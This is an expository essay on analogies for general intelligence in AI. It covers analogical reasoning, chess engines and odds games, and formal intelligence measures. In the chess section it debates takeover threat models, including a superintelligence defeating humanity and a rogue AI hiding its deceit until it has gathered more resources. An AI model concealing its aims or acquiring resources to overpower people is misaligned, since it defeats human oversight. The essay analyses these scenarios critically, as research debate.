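# Metaphors and Analogies for General Intelligence in AI: Games, Sandboxes, Evolution and Other Worlds

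## How an analogy supports a conclusion about AI

General intelligence in a machine would be the ability to learn and succeed at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. People have inferred much of what they believe about it by comparing it with something they know better, such as a chess player, a child in a sandbox, a species under natural selection, or a visitor from another planet. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 such analogies. Some only make AI easier to picture. Others are used to argue that because the familiar thing has a certain property, AI has it too, or will. Anyone can check the premises of such an argument.

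In the dispute over copyright, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, defends training AI systems on copyrighted books by comparing it to his own reading. If copyright covered everything, he argues, he could not read textbooks and learn from them either. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this remark in *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, alongside another comparison. Some scholars liken AI systems to the library, the printing press or the market, which give people access to knowledge that others have built up. Mitchell writes that nobody could make Nadella's case for fair use if Google's Gemini were treated as a library. His defence therefore depends on comparing the system to a human reader, even though both analogies describe the same sort of program.

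A metaphor, such as "the model read the book", describes one thing in terms of another, often without stating which features the two share. An analogy states the comparison and uses it to infer that something true of one thing is also true of the other. The source is the familiar thing (Nadella with his textbooks), and the target is the thing under discussion (a language model in training). A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens or blocks the inference.

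The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of an argument by analogy: the source and target are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows from the form alone. Sometimes the support is very strong, as when engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure from a system of water pipes, because equations of the same shape govern both. In other cases there is no support. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and, if it links A to B and B to C, also links A to C. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but this gives no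 reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

### Relations, causes and facts

Counting similarities is also a poor way to judge everyday analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. Both may also be cylindrical, but their shape makes the analogy no stronger or weaker. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, built a psychological theory on this observation. She distinguishes attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun). People who understand an analogy carry over the relations and drop the attributes.

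Her main case is "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system". The nucleus takes the place of the sun and the electron that of a planet. A hearer infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, and does not infer that the nucleus is yellow. But relations do not all cross over either. The sun is more massive than a planet and it is also hotter, and people transfer "more massive than" while leaving "hotter than" behind. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. In the solar system the connections look like this:

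$$F = \frac{G\, m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

Here $F$ is the attraction between sun and planet, $G$ is the gravitational constant, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the two masses, $R$ is the distance between them, and $a_s$ and $a_p$ are their accelerations. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes around the sun. An equation of the same form describes the atom, with electric charges producing the force, and neither equation includes temperature.

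This theory describes how people interpret an analogy, and a well-connected interpretation can still be false. In the 1920s, for example, physicists gave up the idea that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, therefore treats evaluation as a separate step, in which people check that the inferences fit together and don't contradict what they already know about the target. She also reports that people more readily think of comparisons that are similar on the surface. In one experiment, people had to argue by analogy about a situation that had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. A chatbot that answers in fluent first-person sentences resembles a person on the surface, so it wouldn't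 be surprising if most users first compared it to a person, however it works underneath.

Unlike Gentner, the philosopher Mary Hesse asked when a scientist is entitled to the inference. Her 1966 account lists the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another, then sorts the rows into three kinds. The positive analogy consists of the features the two are known to share, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and any new prediction has to come from these. The table represents similarity between the columns and causal relations within each one. Hesse thought the argument depended on the causal relations. In her view, the feature being carried over must have a causal tie to the shared features, and the known differences must not include anything essential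 to that tie.

The swans fail Hesse's test, but so does Benjamin Franklin's successful analogy between lightning and electricity. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed rods attract the laboratory fluid, so he supposed that they might attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no cause linking the twelve shared properties to attraction by pointed rods, and relied only on the long record of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this case as a reason to think Hesse's condition is too strict.

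John Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule, however elaborate, can separate good analogical arguments from bad ones. Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of daylight, and then grow and join it. Sunrise on mountain peaks on Earth looks the same, so he correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. Dark depressions on the Moon also resemble seas on Earth, but there the same form of argument leads to the false conclusion that they contain water. Norton argues that requiring a causal connection would not rule out the bad argument, since water would indeed have a causal connection with seas. The mountain argument worked because the moving dark patches on the Moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, the height of the peaks (Galileo got about four miles for the tallest)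 follows from the geometry of triangles. The comparison with Earth then hardly matters, and Galileo could just as well have pictured a head turning in lantern light, with the tip of the nose lit first.

Norton calls this the fact of analogy, and on his view an analogical inference is exactly as good as that fact. Engineers already treat the Reynolds analogy this way. It is a simple proportionality that lets them estimate how fast a gas loses heat to the wall of a pipe from how much friction it meets there. They determined how far to trust it by measurement, not by weighing up the resemblances between heat and friction, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow of any kind. The drawback of Norton's view is that an analogy helps least before anybody has established the facts about the target, which is when people most want one.

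### Reid's inhabited planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published an argument that logicians still use as a test case. He noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it is "not unreasonable to think" that they too are "the habitation of various orders of living creatures". Elsewhere he went further and thought life on the six other known planets quite probable, though he admitted that he knew nothing of what it might be like.

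The usual reconstruction sets the Earth beside Mars. Jupiter makes a useful third column.

| Property | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits the Sun and is lit by it | yes | yes | yes |
| Has at least one moon | yes | yes | yes |
| Turns on its axis | yes | yes | yes |
| Is subject to gravity | yes | yes | yes |
| Supports life | yes | inferred | inferred |

(Reid cannot have meant the Martian moons, which astronomers first saw in 1877.) Jupiter matches the Earth in every row, but it is a ball of gas and fluid with no solid surface.

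Reid's argument is weak because most of the Earth's properties he listed do not bring about life. Sunlight contributes, but a moon, a spin and a gravitational pull are common among lifeless bodies. Life on Earth also depends on liquid water and a bearable temperature, and in 1785 nobody could say whether the other planets had them. In Hesse's terms, these two properties belonged to the neutral analogy. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives the inference in its best form: if these properties cause life to flourish on Earth, and Mars has the same properties, then one may infer life on Mars. The form of this inference is acceptable, but Reid had no grounds for the "if" clause.

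Later observers supplied the missing information. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and Mercury has almost no atmosphere. Mars is cold and dry, with very thin air, and decades of spacecraft missions have not confirmed life there.

The strength of Reid's argument depends on how we interpret his claim. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so weak, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. These verdicts are compatible, because Reid's list makes the conclusion worth looking into but doesn't show that it is quite probable.

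### Four questions for any analogy

Together, these accounts give four questions that one can put to any comparison, AI included.

1. **Which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target?** A comparison that never names the pairs is hard to refute, and also hard to learn anything from.
2. **Which causal relation in the source carries the conclusion?** Without one, or at least a strong record of the features occurring together, a list of likenesses is Reid's list.
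3. **Which differences break that relation?** Differences elsewhere are harmless, like the shape of the battery.
4. **Can anyone now study the target directly?** If so, the result of looking outranks the comparison, as it did for lightning and for the planets.

Some analogies are meant to suggest a way of working rather than to make predictions. The physicist George Gamow treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, a translation from an alphabet of four letters into one of twenty. No property of DNA followed from that, but it gave biologists a way to approach the problem. Ratti and Zuchowski call such analogies generative and find one in a proposal by Alex John London about medical AI. Doctors rely on many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they manage the risk with randomised trials. Machine-learning systems are opaque in a similar way, so perhaps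 trials would help there too. The conclusion is only that something is worth trying, so it needs much less support, and a failure does less harm. For example, physicists dropped Lord Kelvin's attempt to treat atoms as vortices when it led nowhere.

### The words "intelligence" and "learning"

All of this assumes that one can describe the target without already relying on a comparison. Mitchell doubts that the field's vocabulary allows this. *AI … Minding Our Language*, by Neil Selwyn in Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises her November 2024 essay in *Science*. In his summary, she calls "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network" "AI-as-mind" metaphors, and argues that the more people take the likeness for granted, the more willing they are to give such systems human roles and responsibilities.

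John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, pushed for the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) calls McCarthy's term marketing from the start, meant to group diverse problems under a label that would appeal to a funder and to keep a distance from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics.

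Mitchell's most concrete worry is about measurement. Thinking of a language model as a kind of mind makes it seem natural to give it an IQ test. Such tests are informative about people partly because people have not memorised large portions of the internet, as a language model may have. A score may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person.

A word that began as a metaphor can stop being one. Boaz Barak notes in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* that "computer" was a human job title from the 1700s, and that NASA employed human computers into the 1960s. Few people now hear a comparison in the word. "Learning" may also stop sounding like a metaphor, and in the meantime writers can describe the procedure it refers to.

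A large language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has about 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Back-propagation calculates how each weight affected the prediction error, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The training program repeats this over very large amounts of text.

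Further training turns the predictor into something people can use. Human workers compare several answers to the same request and choose the best, and developers train the model on those choices. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

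Nadella's comparison pairs the reader with the model, the textbooks with the training text, and the reader's new knowledge with the changed weights. Its conclusion depends on a legal relation rather than a causal one, namely that reading does not infringe copyright because the reader makes no copy. A company that trains a model does make copies, since it has to collect and store the text first. The copying may still be lawful, because fair use is a defence for people who have copied, but the companies need some argument for fair use other than that reading is lawful. The library comparison is also flawed, because a library hands over the book itself, whereas a model mostly holds weights that training on the book has slightly changed.

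An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is everything that responds to them with observations and rewards. Developers can make a language model the core of an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command.

### Barak's doubts, and the trouble with "general"

Barak, a computer scientist writing in 2023, makes a broader complaint than Mitchell does. He thinks modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of object that nobody understands well enough to predict with confidence, and he distrusts any article that uses "AI is like X" to conclude with certainty what AI will cause. He usually grants the sense in which a metaphor is true, then points out a fact about AI that it leaves out.

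Barak's best example concerns the "stochastic parrot", the description by Bender and colleagues of a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. He agrees that pretraining rewards mimicry, but he compares two versions of GPT-3, one with 13 billion weights and one with 175 billion. The smaller gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 14% and the larger 17.7%, so they are nearly equal at mimicry. Yet on three-digit subtraction the smaller scores 9.2% and the larger 94.2%. Whether or not the larger model grasps meaning, its skill at mimicry was a bad predictor of what it could do.

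Barak is equally critical of a metaphor he likes. He thinks human learning is a better model for deep learning than classical statistics. Human students benefit from a curriculum that runs from easy to hard, so by this analogy neural networks should also benefit greatly, but when he wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration.

These are reasons to make analogies narrower, and Barak does not object to comparing one aspect of AI, or one type of system in one use, to something else. Norton would presumably approve of narrower analogies too. Barak's strongest refutations come from studying the target directly, through test results.

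Barak writes that intelligence "is not a single number", which counts against the phrase "general intelligence" itself. Ratings put chess players in order, but even in pure mathematics nobody can rank the best people from top to bottom, because each can prove theorems that another cannot. If ability has many dimensions, then anyone who calls a system generally intelligent has to decide which tasks count, how much each one counts, and whether to measure the system against human performance. They must also decide whether to credit what the system can already do or how quickly it learns something new. A model that knows an enormous amount but is slow to master an unfamiliar task would rank high on the first measure and low on the second. Researchers decide these things differently, which is why the term has no agreed definition.

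## Chess as a model of intelligence and of a stronger opponent

Many early AI researchers let chess stand for all other tasks. In the mid-1960s the mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending scarce computer time at a Moscow physics institute on chess by calling it the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, credits him with the phrase and dates it "probably" to 1966, during a year-long telegraph match against Stanford. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, gives 1965.

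People have since also used chess to illustrate what it would be like to face a mind stronger than any human one. Either use can fail without the other. For example, a machine that wins at chess without having general intelligence may still be a good example of an opponent nobody can beat, even though it is a poor example of general intelligence.

### Why chess looked like a good specimen

In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. His reasons for choosing the game resembled biologists' reasons for studying fruit flies, which are simple and easy to keep in a laboratory, and whose genes work much as those of other animals do. The rules of chess state exactly which moves are legal and what counts as a win. The game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its board of 64 squares suits a digital machine. Shannon also noted that people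 generally believe chess requires thinking, so if a machine played well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

Herbert Simon went further. Whoever built a successful chess machine, he wrote, "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Conclusions about flies carry over to other animals because they share a mechanism of inheritance, whereas chess was linked to intelligence through human players. A person needs planning, concentration and judgement to play well, so good play is evidence of those abilities. Good play by a machine is evidence of them only if there is no other way to play well. Simon and Allen Newell saw this difficulty, and in 1958 they insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. They valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thought.

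### How minimax wins

Shannon had described another way in his own article, the minimax algorithm. A program using it lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, then works backwards to the current position. A simple score counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's.

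Suppose material is equal and White is considering two moves. The queen can capture a pawn defended by another pawn, or a knight can make a quiet move that leaves one of White's pawns undefended. If Black has two replies to each, the tree is two moves deep and ends in four positions.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Pawn takes queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Something else | +1 |
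| Quiet knight move | Black takes the loose pawn | −1 |
| Quiet knight move | Something else | 0 |

Black wants a low score, so each White move is worth only the lowest score that Black can reach after it. White wants a high score, so the program picks the larger of those two values:

$$\max\big(\min(-8, +1),\ \min(-1, 0)\big) = \max(-8, -1) = -1$$

Nothing in the program's calculation represents a trap, although to an onlooker its knight move looks as if it has recognized one. The program's only knowledge of chess beyond the legal moves is in its scoring rule.

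A search one move deep would have stopped at +1 and lost the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and it can affect any program that stops searching before the end of the game. Stopping early is unavoidable. A typical master game has about 84 single moves with some 38 legal choices at each, which makes more than $10^{130}$ possible lines. Alpha–beta pruning saves much of the work. If the program has already found that the knight move is worth −1, it can reject the queen move as soon as it finds the recapture, without looking at Black's other replies.

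Shannon expected a machine of this kind to be slow and weak. He preferred a selective search that would follow only the promising lines, as he thought masters do. But minimax programs improved as computers got faster, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and compared the feat to flying without flapping one's wings. Ensmenger reports that by then research suggested human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely on recognising patterns. Strong play, which was good evidence of wider mental ability in Kasparov, was almost no evidence of it in Deep Blue.

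### Racing fruit flies, and then AlphaZero

Ensmenger argues that chess also did AI some harm. Minimax was easy to program (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes) and easy to modify without breaking it. Chess already had ratings and tournaments, so its programmers could show measurable progress every year, while researchers in other parts of AI could not. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search. The programs kept improving, but they yielded little theory about human thought or about computation. In 1997 McCarthy compared this to what would have happened in genetics if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

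Ensmenger blames minimax more than chess itself, and that part of his argument has held up well. He also wrote in 2011 that computer chess had no "second act", unlike the real fruit fly, which geneticists later used to study wild populations. At the time, the best programs for the board game Go played like advanced amateurs. Go has too many possible moves for minimax, so some researchers hoped it would lead to more general methods.

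Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 100 games to none, according to Mind Matters (2021). AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. It started with only the rules, trained by playing against itself, and in less than 24 hours was stronger than any earlier program, according to an article by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher quoted in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019). It still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

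AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a position deserve attention and who is likely to win. A search follows mainly the recommended moves, and training uses the results of the games to adjust the network's weights. This is close to the selective search that Shannon wanted, except that the program learns its judgement from play instead of having programmers write it by hand.

Chess regained a role in AI research through work on Go, though its influence beyond games is less clear. The AlphaZero procedure works for several games, but each network it produces plays only the game it trained on. Barak and Edelman wrote in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is out of date, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models. But most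 of that training involves neither self-play nor a search through a tree of moves, so it probably owes little to chess.

Deep search is also still in use in Stockfish, which now scores positions with a small neural network but still searches enormous numbers of them. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports the engine's latest win in the Top Chess Engine Championship. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, lost six finals in a row, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 each time. These engines can only play chess, and researchers who wanted to measure general ability have turned to tests built from unfamiliar games.

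### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses chess as a model of a stronger opponent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either man's moves, but his belief still lets him make the testable prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

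His second example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and can plan well enough to get him there.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, apply the idea to a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They expect it to crush humans as easily as chess programs crush the best human players. On this view, our inability to say how the AI would win doesn't count against the prediction.

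Chess has a formula for how lopsided such a contest is. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. When A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Stockfish at 3700 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The gap of 818 points means that Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from a hundred games, probably as two draws. This is only a rough figure, because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

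Boaz Barak's remark that intelligence is not a single number seems to count against any such scale. Yudkowsky answers a similar objection in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, in which a mediocre player called Mr. Humman insists that no number can sum up his style. A young woman replies that Elo requires only that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. It doesn't require a mechanism for general skill inside each player's head. The pattern holds among chess players, but Elo's success doesn't show whether it also holds for conflicts in the world.

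The stronger side also doesn't have to be better at everything. The post on Stockfish shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. People see at once that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as a clear win for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the draw by the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. This is another example of the horizon effect, in an engine that no human can beat. An AI might likewise fail at things that people find easy and still win a conflict with them.

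### Starting without a queen

Chess players start with equal forces, but the blogger titotal points out in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that humanity and a new AI would not. Humans would have the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers. In chess, the player is outside the game and cannot be captured. Titotal tested the effect of unequal forces by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. His rating is about 1100, which gives him a nominal one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game against it.

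Against Stockfish, titotal won about 90% of games when the engine started without its queen and about half when it started without two bishops. When it started without a rook, he needed about 50 games to get his first win. At queen odds, he avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points of material against 30, and once the knights and bishops were gone he had 27 against 18, with fewer ways for the engine to trick him. He was responding to the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, who had compared fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to go into the details. By the same reasoning, titotal replies, Stockfish should have beaten him even without its queen.

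The forum post that counted AlphaZero's losses reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it.

But Stockfish is a poor test of how much skill can do for a player who starts at a disadvantage. It uses minimax search, which assumes the opponent always finds the best reply. A player without a queen loses to such an opponent whatever it does, so the search gives little preference to confusing positions over simple ones. Leela's developers added a setting called contempt, which makes the search allow for weaker replies, and later trained a special network on odds games. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means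 giving up another pawn or two.

The Leela Chess Zero project has described its odds games in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, has reported others in the forum threads *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Ratings are from FIDE, the international chess federation, unless otherwise noted. An International Master is typically rated around 2400 and a grandmaster 2500 or more.

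| Leela starts without | Human side | Time | Points, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (2473), January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
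| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714), 2025 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Players at a Jerusalem club (average 2166), November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen | Players above 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale, to January 2025 | 1 min | 363–83 |
| Queen, for the human's knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz), 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and played at the same handicap nine months apart, but their results were nearly opposite. In between, the developers had replaced an ordinary network with the one trained for odds games. Leela had become better at playing against opponents who make mistakes. Better play in even games does not explain the change, because Leela remained weaker than Stockfish at normal chess.

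This makes titotal's extra queen look much less safe. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human now needs close to International Master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz, which is more than a thousand rating points above titotal's level. The arithmetic about AlphaZero also looks wrong for fast games. In the queen-for-knight challenge, titled players played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, and only Xiong came out ahead.

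Thinking time also matters a great deal. The Elo formula can be used to convert a score into a performance rating. In the slower games in Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% at rook odds, which put it 155 points above the field, a performance of 2321. Against the top grandmasters at blitz, also at rook odds, it scored 75%, which put it 195 points above them, a performance of 2909. The humans therefore did almost 600 points better when they had time to think. For slow games, the project estimates that a fair opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. Even in Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

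The people who run the bots report these results, and many of the games were casual online games, where moving the mouse quickly helps. The Jerusalem event was stricter, with prize money and safeguards against cheating. Most of its players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings.

titotal is still right that some handicap is always enough, since no engine can win with a bare king. But the size of that handicap depends on how well the stronger side exploits mistakes and on how long the weaker side has to think. It also depends on the weaker side's own skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, reckons that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an International Master and perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's material advantages might be very large, but people have never had to use them against an opponent of this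 kind. One reader of the essay replied that an AI would also think far faster than people do, and the odds games suggest that this would hurt the human side badly.

### Conditions that hold on a chessboard

Both players in chess see the whole board, so a missing queen is visible from the first move. Mind Matters gives this perfect information as one feature that many games share, and quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. In his hopeful scenario, people discover a rogue AI early, but another reader objected that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. An AI with few resources could keep quiet until it had more.

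A chess program can also simulate any line of play exactly, because the rules fix which position follows each move. Minimax relies on this, and so did AlphaZero in its games against itself. Nobody has a simulator like that for a war or an economy. Barak and Edelman argue that large social systems are chaotic, so that beyond some point in the future even a very capable forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can check piece by piece, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in long-term strategy.

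In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, one commenter thinks that life as a whole is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replies that someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year ahead. The weather example is a good argument against elaborate long plans, but a weaker one against an opponent that keeps adjusting, like Yudkowsky's driver, who takes a different turn when a road is closed. Chess's fixed rules also protect the weaker player. Stockfish cannot put its queen back on the board or stop the clock, but an AI in the world might acquire resources it did not start with.

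A chess player faces one opponent, who plays without help. The organisers of the queen-for-knight challenge would have refused the prize to anyone they suspected of using an engine. Barak and Edelman point out that outside chess people will use every AI tool they have. They doubt that a firm run by an AI would have a decisive advantage over a competitor run by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

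This reply assumes that the tools stay on the human side and that the human still contributes something. In Yudkowsky's parable, Mr. Humman offers to form a team with a visiting International Master, who declines because explaining a question to Humman would take longer than answering it himself. Yet the Master concedes that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that Humman surely knows many things he does not. A human leader with AI advisers might contribute such knowledge, at least while the AI systems lack it.

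Finally, chess has an agreed winner, and one player's win is always the other's loss. Outside the game, two sides can bargain, both lose, or want things that don't conflict. Yudkowsky can predict a win for Kasparov because the rules define what Kasparov is trying to achieve, but no rules define an AI's goals. He can likewise predict that the passenger in his other example will catch his flight, because the driver knows the city far better than the passenger and wants him to catch it. Superior skill makes an AI likely to achieve its goals, but predicting that humans will lose requires a separate argument that those goals conflict with human ones.

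## General intelligence as skill at unfamiliar games

Chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence because programmers knew the game in advance and could build a machine for it alone. An obvious remedy is to keep the game secret from programmers until the test. A method that works only for chess is then nearly useless, and a machine that still does well probably has abilities that carry over from one game to another.

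### Adding up every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the idea to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, whether it is noughts and crosses or a model of a stock market:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence, and the sum runs over every environment $\mu$ in the set $E$. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected reward in $\mu$, the total it would collect on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

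The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of complexity. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter account of the same measure, Legg and Hutter explain that they could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, and chose to favour the simple ones.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist earns full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

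| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.250. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, so it narrowly loses to an agent that scores zero in two of the three environments.

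A different reference machine might use a programming language that describes B in 2 bits and A in 3. The specialist's score would then drop to 0.125. The generalist would still get 0.244, because it earns the same reward in every environment and the three weights add up to the same total. The generalist would now rank above the specialist, even though neither agent has changed. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee breadth, and which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the language used to describe the environments.

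Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment. This number is roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. A hundred bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but here complexity appears in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two problems with the measure, its dependence on the choice of machine and its bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. The rules of chess would probably take thousands of bits on most machines, so mastery of chess would add practically nothing to the score.

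*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the simplest reference machine, meaning the one with the fewest internal states. This would stop people from choosing a machine to suit their favourite agent, but there is no obvious reason why its short programs should correspond to the tasks that matter. No general procedure can compute $K$, so anyone who wants an actual test has to pick a finite number of games and decide on their weights.

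### Skill that comes from practice

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the specialist in the toy case the same score whether it worked out environment A for itself or its programmer wrote the solution into it. An agent that learns slowly loses some reward while it is learning, but the measure deducts nothing for knowledge the agent had at the start.

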